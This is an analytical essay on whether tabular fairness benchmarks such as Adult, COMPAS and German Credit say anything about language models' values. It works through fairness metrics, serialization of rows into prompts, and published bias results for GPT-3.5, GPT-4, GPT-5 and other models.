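# Do Fairness Tests on Small Tabular Datasets Say Anything About the Values of Frontier AI Models?

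## The datasets, the prompts and the fairness measures

A fairness test on tabular data measures whether a model's predictions about people differ between groups, most often between men and women or between Black and white people. Each row of the table describes one person. Some columns list attributes such as age, job and education, and another records an outcome, such as whether the person repaid a loan. In a tabular task, the model predicts that outcome from the rest of the row. The tester hides the outcome, collects the model's prediction for every row and compares the results across groups.

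Researchers developed these tests for small classifiers, programs that learn one prediction from one table. They now run them on large language models, the general text systems behind chat assistants, by writing each row out as text and asking the model for a prediction. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, tested small open models from Google on three classic fairness datasets. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) reports the usual gap measures for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on at least two of the same three.

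A fairness test on tabular data closely resembles how a small classifier will be used, since all the classifier does is score rows. A general assistant drafts letters, debugs code and answers medical questions, and most of its users will probably never give it a census record. People also have much broader questions about frontier models, meaning the most capable general models of their time. They want to know whether these models treat people fairly in real use, and whether they have anything like a stable commitment to fairness. It is far from obvious that a few old tables can answer those questions.

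### Adult, COMPAS and German Credit

Fairness tests on tabular data nearly always use the same few datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) counted the datasets used in 558 articles on fair machine learning from 2014 to mid-2021. Of more than 200 datasets, Adult was used most often (118 times), followed by COMPAS (81) and German Credit (35).

Adult is a subset of a US government household survey from March 1994. Barry Becker extracted it, and he and Ronny Kohavi, both of the computer company Silicon Graphics, donated it in 1996 to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of test data. According to the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, Kohavi first used it in a paper on making a simple kind of classifier more accurate. The repository's page, *Adult* (1996), lists 48,842 people and 14 fields, including age, education, occupation,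 marital status, role in the household, race, sex, capital gains and weekly working hours. The task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 a year, which is true of about a quarter of them.

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traces the first use of Adult in fairness research to a 2009 paper by Calders and co-workers, who chose the dataset partly because it records sensitive attributes. A much-cited 2013 paper made it popular, and the standard fairness software packages then included it as an example. By 2021, Ding and colleagues had found more than 300 fairness papers that used it.

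COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The dataset comes from the newsroom ProPublica, which in 2016 compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what happened to them afterwards. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters obtained scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request to the sheriff's office. They kept the 11,757 people whom the county had assessed before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a person as a recidivist if a new arrest followed within two years, and they had the full two years of follow-up for the 7,214 people in the comparison.

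The data became famous because the tool's errors differed by race. Among defendants with no new arrest, the tool had rated 45% of Black people as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white people. ProPublica only checked the tool's existing scores, but fairness researchers later turned the audit into a prediction task. The task is to predict whether the police will arrest a person again within two years, based on age, sex, race, the current charge and the number of earlier offences. About 45% of the people in the table did have a new arrest.

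German Credit is the smallest and oldest of the tables. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) credits it to Hans Hofmann, a professor who donated 1,000 rows with 20 fields each. Each row describes a customer of a regional bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, with fields that include the state of the checking account, savings, the size of the loan in Deutschmarks, its purpose (such as a used car, furniture or a television), housing, job, and whether the customer had a telephone in their name. The bank had granted all of these loans. The task is to classify each customer as a good or bad risk, and 700 were good. Under the page's scoring rule, classifying a bad customer as good counts five times as much as the reverse. Many testers compare men with women on this table, although the corrected release, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German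 Credit* (2019), warns that nobody can recover a customer's sex from it.

Fabris and colleagues document serious defects in all three tables. They think the tables became standard because early, influential papers happened to use them and later researchers needed something to compare new methods with. The tables do have merit, since they come from actual human processes, record a protected attribute (a trait such as sex or race on which unequal treatment is often unlawful), and contain groups that differ in base rate, the share who truly have the outcome. Language models played no part in the choice of these tables.

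### From a row to a prompt

A language model reads text, so the tester has to turn the row into text first. This step is serialization. Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues (2022), in *TabLLM*, split the input into two parts: a string that a function builds from the column names and the row's values, and a short question about the outcome. For an invented person from Adult, with most of the fields left out, the result looks like this:

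> The age is 38. The education is Bachelors. The occupation is Sales. The sex is Female. The hours per week is 45. Does this person earn more than $50,000 a year? Yes or no?

The model continues the text, and a fixed mapping turns its answer into a class, 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". Hegselmann and colleagues had access to the model's probabilities, so they could compare those for "Yes" and "No" without having to interpret a written reply.

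This gives testers a lot of freedom. Hegselmann and colleagues alone tried nine serializations. Some were plain lists, some were sentences written by another language model, and some deliberately attached the column names to the wrong values to test how much the names mattered. Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, put one field and its value on each line. They kept ten of Adult's fourteen fields and dropped race to concentrate on sex. Their COMPAS prompt also has a field for "risk" with values such as Low and High. This appears to be the commercial tool's own rating. If so, the prompt gave the language model a rating from the system that ProPublica had faulted.

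Other prompt choices change what the test measures. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) describes prompts for Adult and COMPAS with the sex and race fields both removed. The Adult prompt in *Prompt Fairness* (2025) rewrites the row as a narrative, adds background about the dataset and about income in general, tells the model to treat gender and race as inaccessible, and asks for an explanation along with the prediction. A gap between groups under that prompt partly reflects how well the model follows the instruction about gender and race. Removing the sex and race fields may not hide those traits from the model either, because other fields can reveal them. For example, Adult's field for household role includes the values "Husband" and "Wife".

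Testers also differ in how much they show the model beforehand. In zero-shot use, the model gets only the row and the question, so it has to rely on the field names and what it learned in training. In few-shot use, the prompt also contains some solved rows; Liu and colleagues included 50, drawn at random for each person they asked about. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on solved rows, and Liu and colleagues did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with the whole training table. (Hegselmann and colleagues use "few-shot" to mean fine-tuning on a handful of rows.) A fine-tuned model is close to an older, small classifier, and its gaps depend a lot on the table it was trained on. Zero-shot results are the most likely to reflect what the model had learned before the test.

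### The formulas and a worked example

Ŷ = 1 means that the model predicts the favourable outcome for a person, Y = 1 means that the person truly has that outcome, and A is the person's group, either a or b. P(… | …) is the proportion of the people described after the bar for whom the statement before the bar is true.

The demographic parity difference, also called the statistical parity difference, compares how often each group gets the favourable prediction:

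|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)|

The equal opportunity difference makes the same comparison among the truly qualified only:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)|

Equal opportunity comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, who derived it as a looser version of a stricter condition, equalized odds:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

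With y = 1, this requires equal true positive rates, the shares of qualified people whom the model labels qualified. With y = 0, it requires equal false positive rates, the shares of unqualified people whom the model labels qualified. A model can fail either requirement, so a single score has to combine the gaps in the two rates. Tenorio and colleagues report the larger gap. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) adds the two gaps, which gives a scale from 0 to 2.

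Suppose a model has predicted incomes for 100 men and 100 women. The figures are invented, but the women's are fairly realistic. Ding and colleagues note that $50,000 was at the 89th percentile of women's incomes in 1994.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 100 | 100 |
| Truly earn above the threshold | 30 | 10 |
| Model predicts "above" | 35 | 8 |
| Of those predictions, correct | 24 | 5 |
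| Of those predictions, wrong | 11 | 3 |

The model labels 35% of the men and 8% of the women "above", so the demographic parity difference is 0.35 − 0.08 = 0.27. It correctly labels 24 of the 30 high-earning men (0.80) and 5 of the 10 high-earning women (0.50), so the equal opportunity difference is 0.30. It wrongly labels 11 of the 70 men below the threshold (0.157) and 3 of the 90 women below it (0.033), so the false positive rates differ by about 0.12. The equalized odds difference is 0.30 if defined as the larger of these two gaps and about 0.42 if defined as their sum.

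Overall accuracy, by contrast, is higher for women. The model is right about 83 of the men and 92 of the women, because "below" is usually the right answer for a woman in this table. Real classifiers show the same pattern on Adult. Ding and colleagues trained a standard one that was 85% accurate overall and 92.7% accurate on women.

A perfect model would still have a parity gap. It would predict "above" for 30 men and 10 women, a difference of 0.20, while its equal opportunity difference would be zero. This was one of Hardt and colleagues' two objections to demographic parity. The other was that a firm can satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. Improving one measure can therefore worsen another, so a paper that reports only one has chosen which kind of fairness to test.

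The opportunity gap also depends on very few people. Only ten women in the example earn above the threshold, and if the model had correctly classified one more of them, the gap would have been 0.20. Real test sets are larger, but the problem remains because the measure counts only people with the favourable outcome, which excludes most of the women in Adult.

A model can also get a gap of zero on all of these measures by giving everyone the same answer, as Hardt and colleagues point out in passing. In Tenorio and colleagues' zero-shot runs on Adult, two of the three models scored exactly 50% on a test set that was half high earners, with every gap at 0.00. These models could not do the task, so their zero gaps don't show whether they are fair.

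The meaning of a parity gap depends on how the test rows were chosen. Tenorio and colleagues chose test rows so that each combination of race and income was equally common. A perfect model would have a parity gap of zero on those rows but not on the original Adult dataset, so a gap of 0.08 in their study is not comparable with a gap of 0.08 in a study that kept the original proportions. Papers also differ in the sign they give the gap. Liu and colleagues subtract the majority's rate from the minority's, so a disadvantage for the minority is negative, while Le Quy and colleagues subtract in the other direction.

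ProPublica's counts for the COMPAS tool add a complication, because the tool predicts the unfavourable outcome ("will reoffend"). It rated 59% of Black and 35% of white defendants as medium or high risk, a parity difference of 0.24 whichever outcome is coded as 1. The equal opportunity difference does depend on the coding. If 1 means no new arrest, the difference is 0.21, based on the 55% of Black and 77% of white non-reoffenders whom the tool rated low risk. If 1 means a new arrest, it is 0.20, based on the reoffenders rated medium or high risk. The two values are close here, but they describe different people and different mistakes, and they may not be close on another dataset.

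Finally, the choice of prompt can change the result as much as the choice of model. With four solved rows in the prompt, chosen evenly across race and income, the larger of Tenorio and colleagues' models had an equal opportunity difference of 0.11 on Adult. With eight rows chosen the same way, the difference fell to 0.02 and accuracy fell from 65% to 58%. Across all their runs, the fairness figures varied more with the method of choosing examples than with the model. These models had only one and two billion parameters and were not trained to follow instructions, so frontier models may not be as unsteady. But a gap on Adult still depends on the prompt and the set of rows as well as the model.

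### Five claims that a score might support

A tabular test becomes a proxy task when somebody uses its result as evidence about something harder to measure, called the target. The target may be close to the test, such as how the model would treat loan applicants at a bank. It may also be a value property, which is a stable tendency of the model to weigh people, norms or goals in a certain way across many tasks. Fairness and honesty, if a model has them, are value properties. Much of the dispute over tabular tests comes from confusing different targets, so it helps to distinguish five claims. Suppose a model has shown the gap of 0.30 from the example above.

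- The detection claim is that the model shows a bias in at least one setting. Example: given these rows and this prompt, it overlooks high-earning women more often than high-earning men.
- The same-use claim is that the result holds where the model does that same kind of task in practice. Example: a lender that has the model estimate applicants' incomes from their records will find it underrating women.
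- The ranking claim is that a model which scores as fairer on the proxy is also fairer in the target setting. Example: a rival model with a gap of 0.10 on Adult will treat men and women more evenly when it screens job applications.
- The mitigation claim is that a fix which reduces bias on the proxy also reduces it in the target setting. Example: an instruction to ignore sex closes the gap on Adult, so it will close the gap in screening too.
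- The disposition claim is that the result reveals a general value property of the model. Example: the model holds women in lower regard, whatever the task.

One properly run test is enough to support the detection claim, provided that the gap is larger than chance would produce and that it counts as bias, which is debatable. Each of the other claims needs a further premise about how the model behaves outside the test dataset, and these premises differ. The ranking claim needs only the order of the models to carry over, so a test could in principle help a buyer choose between two models even if the size of the gap did not predict how unfair either would be. A gap may also carry over to a bank's records while the fix does not, because the fix worked only for one wording of the prompt.

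The disposition claim is by far the most demanding, since it covers tasks that look nothing like a row of fields. If the gap disappeared or changed direction on a single large task, that would be strong evidence against the disposition claim but would not affect the detection claim. The disposition claim also bears most directly on the values of frontier models. Fabris and colleagues already advise scepticism about sweeping real-world conclusions from Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, and most of the work they surveyed concerned systems far narrower than a general assistant.

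There are three views on how much a tabular result can show about a model's values. The first is that the tests expose biases that a model has absorbed from its training text and carries into its decisions, which is how Liu and colleagues interpret the gaps they found in GPT-3.5. The second is that the tests measure knowledge more than fairness, because a model that has learned how incomes or arrests differ between groups will reproduce the difference when asked to guess. The third and narrowest view is that a tabular result can count as evidence, but only for a model that people actually use to score records.

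## The view that tabular tests expose biases a model carries

The case for treating a tabular gap as a sign of a model's own bias fits into four steps.

1. In a zero-shot test, the model has seen no training rows from the task.
2. Any gap between groups must therefore come from what the model already holds, meaning the associations it absorbed from its training text.
3. The model brings the same associations to its other tasks.
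4. So a gap on a table is a sign of how the model will treat people elsewhere.

This view is appealing because a language model in a zero-shot test can rely only on what it learned before the test, whereas a small classifier's gaps between groups reflect the table it was trained on. On this view, the age of the data hardly matters, because a prejudice about women's earnings should show up on incomes from 1994 as well as on today's. A table also offers thousands of records in one format, each with a known sex and outcome, which is hard to get from ordinary conversations.

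Liu and colleagues come closest to making the full argument. They concluded that social biases are "inherent within the LLMs themselves" and come from the pretraining text as well as the task's data.

### GPT-3.5 against ordinary classifiers

Liu and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to classify people from Adult, German Credit and COMPAS. For comparison, they trained two ordinary kinds of classifier on the same tables. One was a random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote on each prediction, and the other was a small neural network with three hidden layers. They ran every experiment five times. On Adult and German Credit they compared women with men, and on COMPAS they compared African-American defendants with everyone else.

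When the prompt contained no labelled examples, GPT-3.5 labelled 46.4% of the men in Adult and 6.5% of the women as earning above $50,000. In the original table, about 30% of men and 11% of women earn that much, so GPT-3.5's rate was too high for men and too low for women, and the gap between them was roughly double the real one. It correctly labelled 84.0% of the high-earning men but only 35.7% of the high-earning women, an equal opportunity difference of 0.483, compared with 0.123 for the neural network. The exaggerated gap is better evidence of bias than a gap alone, since a model that only repeated the true rates would not exaggerate them.

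On COMPAS, GPT-3.5 predicted no new arrest for 39.5% of African-American defendants and 81.7% of other defendants, a parity gap of 0.423. The random forest's gap was 0.271.

The researchers then changed what GPT-3.5 got to see. The table gives the size of each gap, whichever group it favoured.

| GPT-3.5 setting | Adult, parity | Adult, opportunity | COMPAS, parity | COMPAS, opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
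| Zero-shot | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.423 | 0.334 |
| Zero-shot, sex or race removed | 0.287 | 0.273 | 0.239 | 0.157 |
| 50 solved rows in the prompt | 0.257 | 0.271 | 0.252 | 0.214 |
| 50 solved rows with flipped answers | 0.148 | 0.037 | 0.028 | 0.077 |
| Fine-tuned on the training table | 0.190 | 0.071 | 0.193 | 0.148 |

Liu and colleagues took nearly all of this as support for inherent bias, but some of it is weak support. For example, when the solved rows in the prompt were given the wrong labels, the gaps between groups nearly vanished, which the researchers read as a reversal of the model's bias. But examples that contradict the real pattern would shrink the gap in any model that learns from examples, whatever caused the gap. The wrong labels also lowered accuracy on COMPAS to 48% for African-American defendants and 41% for the others, which is worse than tossing a coin.

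The fine-tuning result points the other way. According to the paper's abstract, gaps remained larger than those of ordinary classifiers even after the model was given solved examples or fine-tuned. The detailed figures don't support that. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 had smaller gaps than both ordinary classifiers on COMPAS, and a smaller opportunity gap than the neural network on Adult. With just 50 solved rows, its parity gap on COMPAS was slightly smaller than the random forest's. So whatever bias GPT-3.5 had about women and Black defendants acted like a strong starting assumption that data could largely override. It would still do harm when the model is used without such data.

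### GPT-4 and the base rates

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) included a fairness test on Adult in *DecodingTrust*, a broad audit of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They wrote out all fourteen fields for each person and drew 200 test rows at a time. Their design stands out because they controlled the base rates. They took the share of high earners among the men in the test rows and subtracted the share among the women. The result is 0 when men and women are equally likely to be high earners, and 1 when every man is a high earner and no woman is.

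Test rows with a value of 0 offer the best support for the bias view, because a perfect model would show no gap on them. On these rows, GPT-3.5 had a parity gap of 0.17 by sex, 0.14 by race and 0.09 by age. GPT-4's gaps were 0.21, 0.16 and 0.14. With 200 rows split evenly between two groups, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 0.14 (the usual 95% margin). Both gaps by sex exceed that margin, and GPT-4's gap by race narrowly does. The other gaps are at or below it. The differences between the two models are too small to rank them.

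Next, Wang and colleagues put 32 solved rows in the prompt and varied the difference between men's and women's rates of high income in those rows, while keeping it at 0 in the test rows. When men and women in the examples were equally likely to earn a high income, GPT-4's parity gap was 0.10. When all the men in the examples were high earners and none of the women were, it was 0.28. GPT-3.5's gap rose from 0.033 to 0.12. The researchers called the models "intrinsically biased to certain groups", but even if they are, changing the examples nearly tripled GPT-4's gap.

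They also reported that balanced examples make GPT-4 much fairer, with a parity gap of 0.71 without examples, 0.38 with 16 and 0.30 with 32. The first drop is suspect because the 0.71 seems to come from test rows with a value of 1 and the other two figures from rows with a value of 0.5. If there are as many men as women and the value is 1, the parity gap must equal twice the accuracy minus one, and GPT-4's reported accuracy of 85.5% gives exactly 0.71. (A perfect model would score 1.00 on those rows, the worst possible gap, which is part of the main evidence for the view that these tests measure knowledge.) The drop from 0.38 to 0.30 is more trustworthy.

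### The same test on models from 2025

The two studies tested GPT-3.5 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, but their main result has held up. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* includes zero-shot runs on Adult with four much stronger models, using test rows that keep the dataset's original proportions. The last line of the table averages four kinds of ordinary classifier with no fairness correction.

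| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap, sex | Opportunity gap, sex | Opportunity gap, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 0.262 | 0.316 | 0.219 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 82% | 0.250 | 0.289 | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 0.290 | 0.142 | 0.098 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 75% | 0.445 | 0.492 | 0.336 |
| Ordinary classifiers | 85% | 0.181 | 0.096 | 0.077 |

GPT-5 was nearly as accurate as the ordinary classifiers, but its opportunity gap between the sexes was about three times theirs. Predicting well on Adult therefore doesn't require a gap that large. GPT-5's gap was smaller than GPT-3.5's (0.316 versus 0.483), but this may not reflect progress, because the two studies used different prompts and different fields.

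On COMPAS, the same researchers tested only a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini. Its gaps by race were large, at 0.608 for parity and 0.778 for opportunity, compared with 0.287 and 0.236 for the ordinary classifiers. Fine-tuning on the full training table reduced the opportunity gap only to 0.618. On Adult, the fine-tuned model's opportunity gap between the sexes was just 0.055. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had an opportunity gap by race of 0.117 on COMPAS after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can therefore override a model's starting assumptions, but it did not do so reliably.

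*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* also reports that GPT-4o-mini's zero-shot parity gap was 0.143 on test rows with balanced sexes and incomes, but 0.258 on rows in their natural proportions. The opportunity gap hardly changed (0.148 and 0.158), so it is probably the safer measure for comparisons between the sexes on Adult.

### Whether the model has seen the table before

"Zero-shot" describes the prompt. It says little about the training text, and Adult has been on the public web since 1996.

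Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, devised tests for whether a model has memorised a table. In one, they showed the model the first rows of the file and asked it to continue word for word, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could do for Adult. In three others, they asked for material from random places in the file, such as the next row or a missing value, and found no sign that either model had memorised Adult. Several open models, including Llama 3.1 405B, also continued the opening rows but not random ones. The researchers stress that a model's failure on these tests is weak evidence against memorisation, since it may have memorised rows that nobody has extracted.

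Later work is consistent with this. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports that six newer open models recovered none of 250 masked values from Adult, but says that verbatim recall is an unreliable guide to what data a model was trained on. In *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B identified Adult by name and described its uses. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) lists Adult and German Credit among the datasets at high risk of contamination.

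These models probably do not recall individual people's records from Adult, but Bordt and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had learned its column names, its permitted values and some of its statistical patterns. The *DecodingTrust* prompt makes the dataset easy to recognize because it includes "final weight", a survey weight that no employer or lender would record. This blurs the contrast between bias from the pretraining text and bias from the task's own data, because the task's data is part of the pretraining text. Some of a zero-shot gap on Adult may come from memory of one old survey, and there is little reason to expect such a memory to affect how a model handles a job application. How much of the gap this explains is unclear, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because GPT-3.5 heavily exaggerated the survey's real difference.

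### What removing sex or race shows

Liu and colleagues' best evidence is their removal experiment. When they deleted the sex field and left the rest of each row unchanged, the opportunity gap on Adult fell from 0.483 to 0.273, so the stated sex must have caused the difference. GPT-3.5 was therefore giving people different answers partly because of their listed sex, which is unequal treatment in a plain sense, whatever its origin.

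The remaining gap of 0.273 is much harder to interpret. The prompt still contained marital status and household role, which can reveal a person's sex. It also contained occupation, weekly hours and capital gains, which help predict income and differ on average between men and women. So the gap reflects, in unknown proportions, at least both the model's inference of a person's sex and its ordinary reasoning from their work.

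The gap that remained on COMPAS after race was removed can be explained without assuming the model is prejudiced, because the prompt still listed earlier offences and, apparently, the commercial tool's own racially uneven rating. GPT-3.5's remaining gaps were 0.239 and 0.157, both smaller than those of the random forest, which could not have absorbed stereotypes from the internet.

Swapping the sex in each record would have been more informative than deleting it. Researchers could change "Male" to "Female" and "Husband" to "Wife", keep everything else the same, and count how often the model's answer changes. That would directly measure the effect of sex, both stated and implied. Liu and colleagues did not report such a test.

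### A fair score from a useless classifier

A small gap between groups is often not a sign of fairness, as the German Credit dataset shows. Liu and colleagues found that zero-shot GPT-3.5 called 98.0% of the women and 98.4% of the men good risks. The parity gap was 0.004 and the opportunity gap 0.028, both close to the ideal of zero. But accuracy was 47% for women and 56% for men, about what guessing would achieve. The gaps were small because the model gave nearly every applicant the same answer. The researchers suspected that the table's vague field names were to blame.

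Other models have shown the same pattern. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open models on loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States, using German Credit for Germany. Two dummy classifiers, one that approved everyone and one that rejected everyone, had gaps of zero, as expected. So did Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, on all three tables in the researchers' default format. In zero-shot use, the models often gave everyone the same answer, and none beat a simple statistical classifier in the default format.

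A third dummy classifier guessed at random. On German Credit, it had a parity gap of 0.15 and an opportunity gap of 0.38, both larger than those of any language model in the comparison. Random guesses can't be prejudiced, but the test set had only about 200 people, and far fewer creditworthy women, so a few lucky or unlucky guesses were enough to produce these gaps. Any claim to have found a bias on a table this small needs an estimate of chance variation, which many published gaps lack.

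The German Credit results get little attention, but they count against the idea that a bias on one table will show up elsewhere. With 50 labeled examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 reached 61% accuracy, about as good as the random forest, and its fairness gaps were only 0.011 and 0.003. The dataset's corrected release warns that the sex labels are unreliable, but that should not matter much here, because the word "female" still appeared in the prompt, so a general prejudice against women in money matters could have affected the model's predictions. On Adult, the same model with the same number of examples had an opportunity gap of 0.271. Any bias GPT-3.5 had about women seems to have concerned their incomes more than their creditworthiness.

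### Evidence of a common cause across tasks

The hardest part of the argument to support is the claim that a model brings the same associations to other tasks. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for it. The paper's fairness reward model is a small language model that scores the fairness of a single step in another model's written reasoning.

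The researchers trained the scorer on written reasoning about 4,395 questions from BBQ, a benchmark of short scenarios. The scenarios often lack the facts needed for an answer, so a model that answers anyway may be relying on a stereotype. Several Llama models wrote the reasoning, which came to 255,000 steps, and GPT-4o-mini supplied the training labels by marking each step as biased or unbiased.

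They applied the finished scorer, without further training, to three quite different tasks: predicting reoffending from COMPAS records, judging whether online comments are toxic, and guessing people's occupations from short biographies. For each case, a small Llama model wrote 32 separate lines of reasoning, each ending in an answer. The scorer averaged its scores over the steps in each line to get a number r between 0 and 1, and the final answer was a vote in which each line counted in proportion to

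exp(r / 0.2)

In one COMPAS case, a line of reasoning that cited the defendant's race as a risk factor led to "high risk" and scored 0.70. Another, which disregarded race, led to "low risk" and scored 0.93. The formula gave the second about 3.2 times as much weight as the first.

Gaps shrank on all three tasks, with little or no loss of accuracy. The difference in false positive rates between Black and white defendants fell by 25% to 75%, gaps on the comments by up to 40%, and gender gaps on the biographies by more than 20%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a gap on COMPAS is purely a quirk of tabular data, because a scorer trained to detect stereotyped reasoning in everyday scenarios also helped reduce the gap on criminal records.

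However, it may have found something cruder than a shared bias. Hall and colleagues observed that GPT-4o-mini tended to label a step as biased because it named a group, even when the step only restated the question. Its labels matched human judgments 75% of the time, while the humans, three of the paper's authors, agreed with one another 88% of the time. A scorer trained on such labels partly rewards reasoning that leaves race out. Leaving race out also shrank GPT-3.5's gap on COMPAS, and would tend to shrink gaps on many tasks even if the gaps had different causes.

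The transfer also depended on how the scorer was trained and which model made the decisions. When Hall and colleagues used BBQ's answer key as the labels and scored whole lines of reasoning instead of individual steps, the resulting scorer widened the gaps on COMPAS. When Mistral-7B made the decisions, the original scorer narrowed the equalized odds gap on COMPAS but left a larger opportunity gap than a plain majority vote. All the models that made the decisions were small.

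*DecodingTrust* contains some evidence against a common cause. Besides the test on Adult, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether they agreed with stereotyped statements about 24 demographic groups. Under ordinary instructions, neither model was strongly biased on most of the topics, although both agreed with stereotypes when the instructions pushed them to. So the same two models looked biased when they guessed incomes but fairly unbiased when asked for opinions. Perhaps OpenAI had trained them to avoid offensive statements without changing the assumptions behind their guesses. If so, the tabular test catches a bias that the opinion test misses. But the two tests may instead measure unrelated things, and neither result shows which explanation is right.

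### Which claims the evidence reaches

The claim that these tests detect bias holds for Adult and COMPAS. Several older and newer models recognised high-earning women less often than high-earning men, by margins well beyond chance, and the removal experiment shows that GPT-3.5 used the stated sex and race. The zero-shot results on German Credit do not support such a claim in either direction.

These studies give some support to the same-use claim. A lender that had one of these models guess incomes from bare records would have good reason to expect problems with women's records. But the size of those problems would depend on the lender's prompt, including any solved examples in it, and none of the studies examined a model in actual use.

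The ranking claim has a problem even on Adult, where Gemini 2.5 Flash had a larger parity gap between the sexes than GPT-5 but an opportunity gap less than half as large. Which model looks fairer therefore depends on the measure. Until a tester has a reason to prefer one measure, there is no ranking to apply to another setting.

The fairness reward model only partly supports the mitigation claim, because its proxy was BBQ and a table, COMPAS, was one of the targets. None of these studies developed a fix on a table and then tested it on a different kind of task. Even on a single table, fixes did not carry over well between models. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, eight ways of choosing solved examples for the prompt cut DeepSeek-v3.2's opportunity gap between the sexes from 0.492 to 0.083 on average, but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.142 to 0.186.

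The bias view depends most on the remaining claim, about the model's disposition, and this evidence does not establish it. Supporting that claim would require gaps that point in the same direction across many unlike tasks, but GPT-3.5's gaps don't do so even across two tables about money.

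## The view that tabular tests measure knowledge rather than fairness

Someone who knows that American men earned much more than American women in 1994 will answer "above $50,000" more often for the men in Adult, and will probably get more rows right that way. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about who earns what and whom the police arrest, and using that information improves their accuracy on the Adult and COMPAS tasks. On the view that these tests measure knowledge, the gap between groups in a model's predictions may therefore come from an accurate picture of an unequal society. If so, then oddly for a fairness test, the best scores will tend to go to models with little knowledge.

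### What knowledge alone would produce

Write p for a group's base rate, TPR for the model's true positive rate in that group and FPR for its false positive rate. The share of the group that the model labels high earners is

TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

Suppose that both rates are the same for men and women, so that the model satisfies equalized odds exactly. Subtracting the women's share from the men's leaves

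parity gap = (TPR − FPR) × (p_men − p_women)

TPR − FPR measures how well a model distinguishes high earners from everyone else. It is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. In Adult, 30.4% of the men and 10.9% of the women are high earners, so the guessing model has a parity gap of 0 and the perfect model has a gap of 0.195. If two models each have the same error rates for men as for women, the one with the higher TPR − FPR gets the worse parity score.

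Real models can fall outside that range. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* reports a zero-shot language model with an accuracy of 76.8% on Adult and a parity gap between the sexes of 0.262. A model with equal error rates for men and women cannot have a gap above 0.195, so this model's error rates must have differed between the two groups. An accurate classifier can also have a gap below 0.195. In the same paper, one fairness correction reduced the ordinary classifiers' parity gap from 0.181 to 0.133 and lowered their accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

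Wang and colleagues ran the zero-shot test in *DecodingTrust* on three sets of rows, in which the men's rate of high income exceeded the women's by 0, 0.5 and 1. Comparing results across these sets helps to separate how much of the gap between a model's predictions for men and women comes from its skill at predicting income.

| Difference in base rates | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-3.5 parity gap | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 parity gap | Perfect predictor's gap |
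|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.5% | 0.17 | 72.5% | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 68.5% | 0.31 | 78.5% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73.0% | 0.46 | 85.5% | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Suppose now that a model separates high from low earners equally well in both sexes but is readier to answer "yes" for a man. The formula gains a constant:

parity gap = offset + (TPR − FPR) × (p_men − p_women)

The published figures fit this closely. GPT-4's gap starts at 0.21 and rises by 0.50 over the full range, so the formula predicts 0.46 for the middle set, and the measured gap was 0.47. For GPT-3.5 the formula predicts 0.315, and the measured gap was 0.31. Each figure comes from only 200 rows, so some of this agreement is probably luck. When the base rates differ most, GPT-4 looks much less fair than GPT-3.5, with a gap 0.25 larger. Only 0.04 of that difference remains when the base rates are equal. The other 0.21 reflects GPT-4's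 greater skill at guessing incomes.

### Accurate knowledge on balanced rows

Even accurate knowledge of a population can cause mistakes if the test rows differ from that population. The offset therefore isn't necessarily evidence of bias, even though a gap on rows with equal base rates consists entirely of mistakes.

A model that has learned the base rates can use them as starting odds. In Adult, the odds of being a high earner are 0.304/0.696, or about 0.44, for a man and 0.109/0.891, or about 0.12, for a woman. A man is therefore more likely than not to be a high earner only if the rest of his record is more than 2.3 times as common among high-earning men as among other men. For a woman, the ratio has to be more than 8.2. These thresholds are right for Adult as a whole but wrong for rows that a tester has picked so that equal shares of men and women earn a high income. A model that applies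 them there will misclassify some high-earning women as low earners. Fields that correlate with sex, such as household role and weekly hours, can have the same effect when the prompt leaves sex out. The *DecodingTrust* prompt dates each person to 1996 and doesn't indicate that the rows are balanced.

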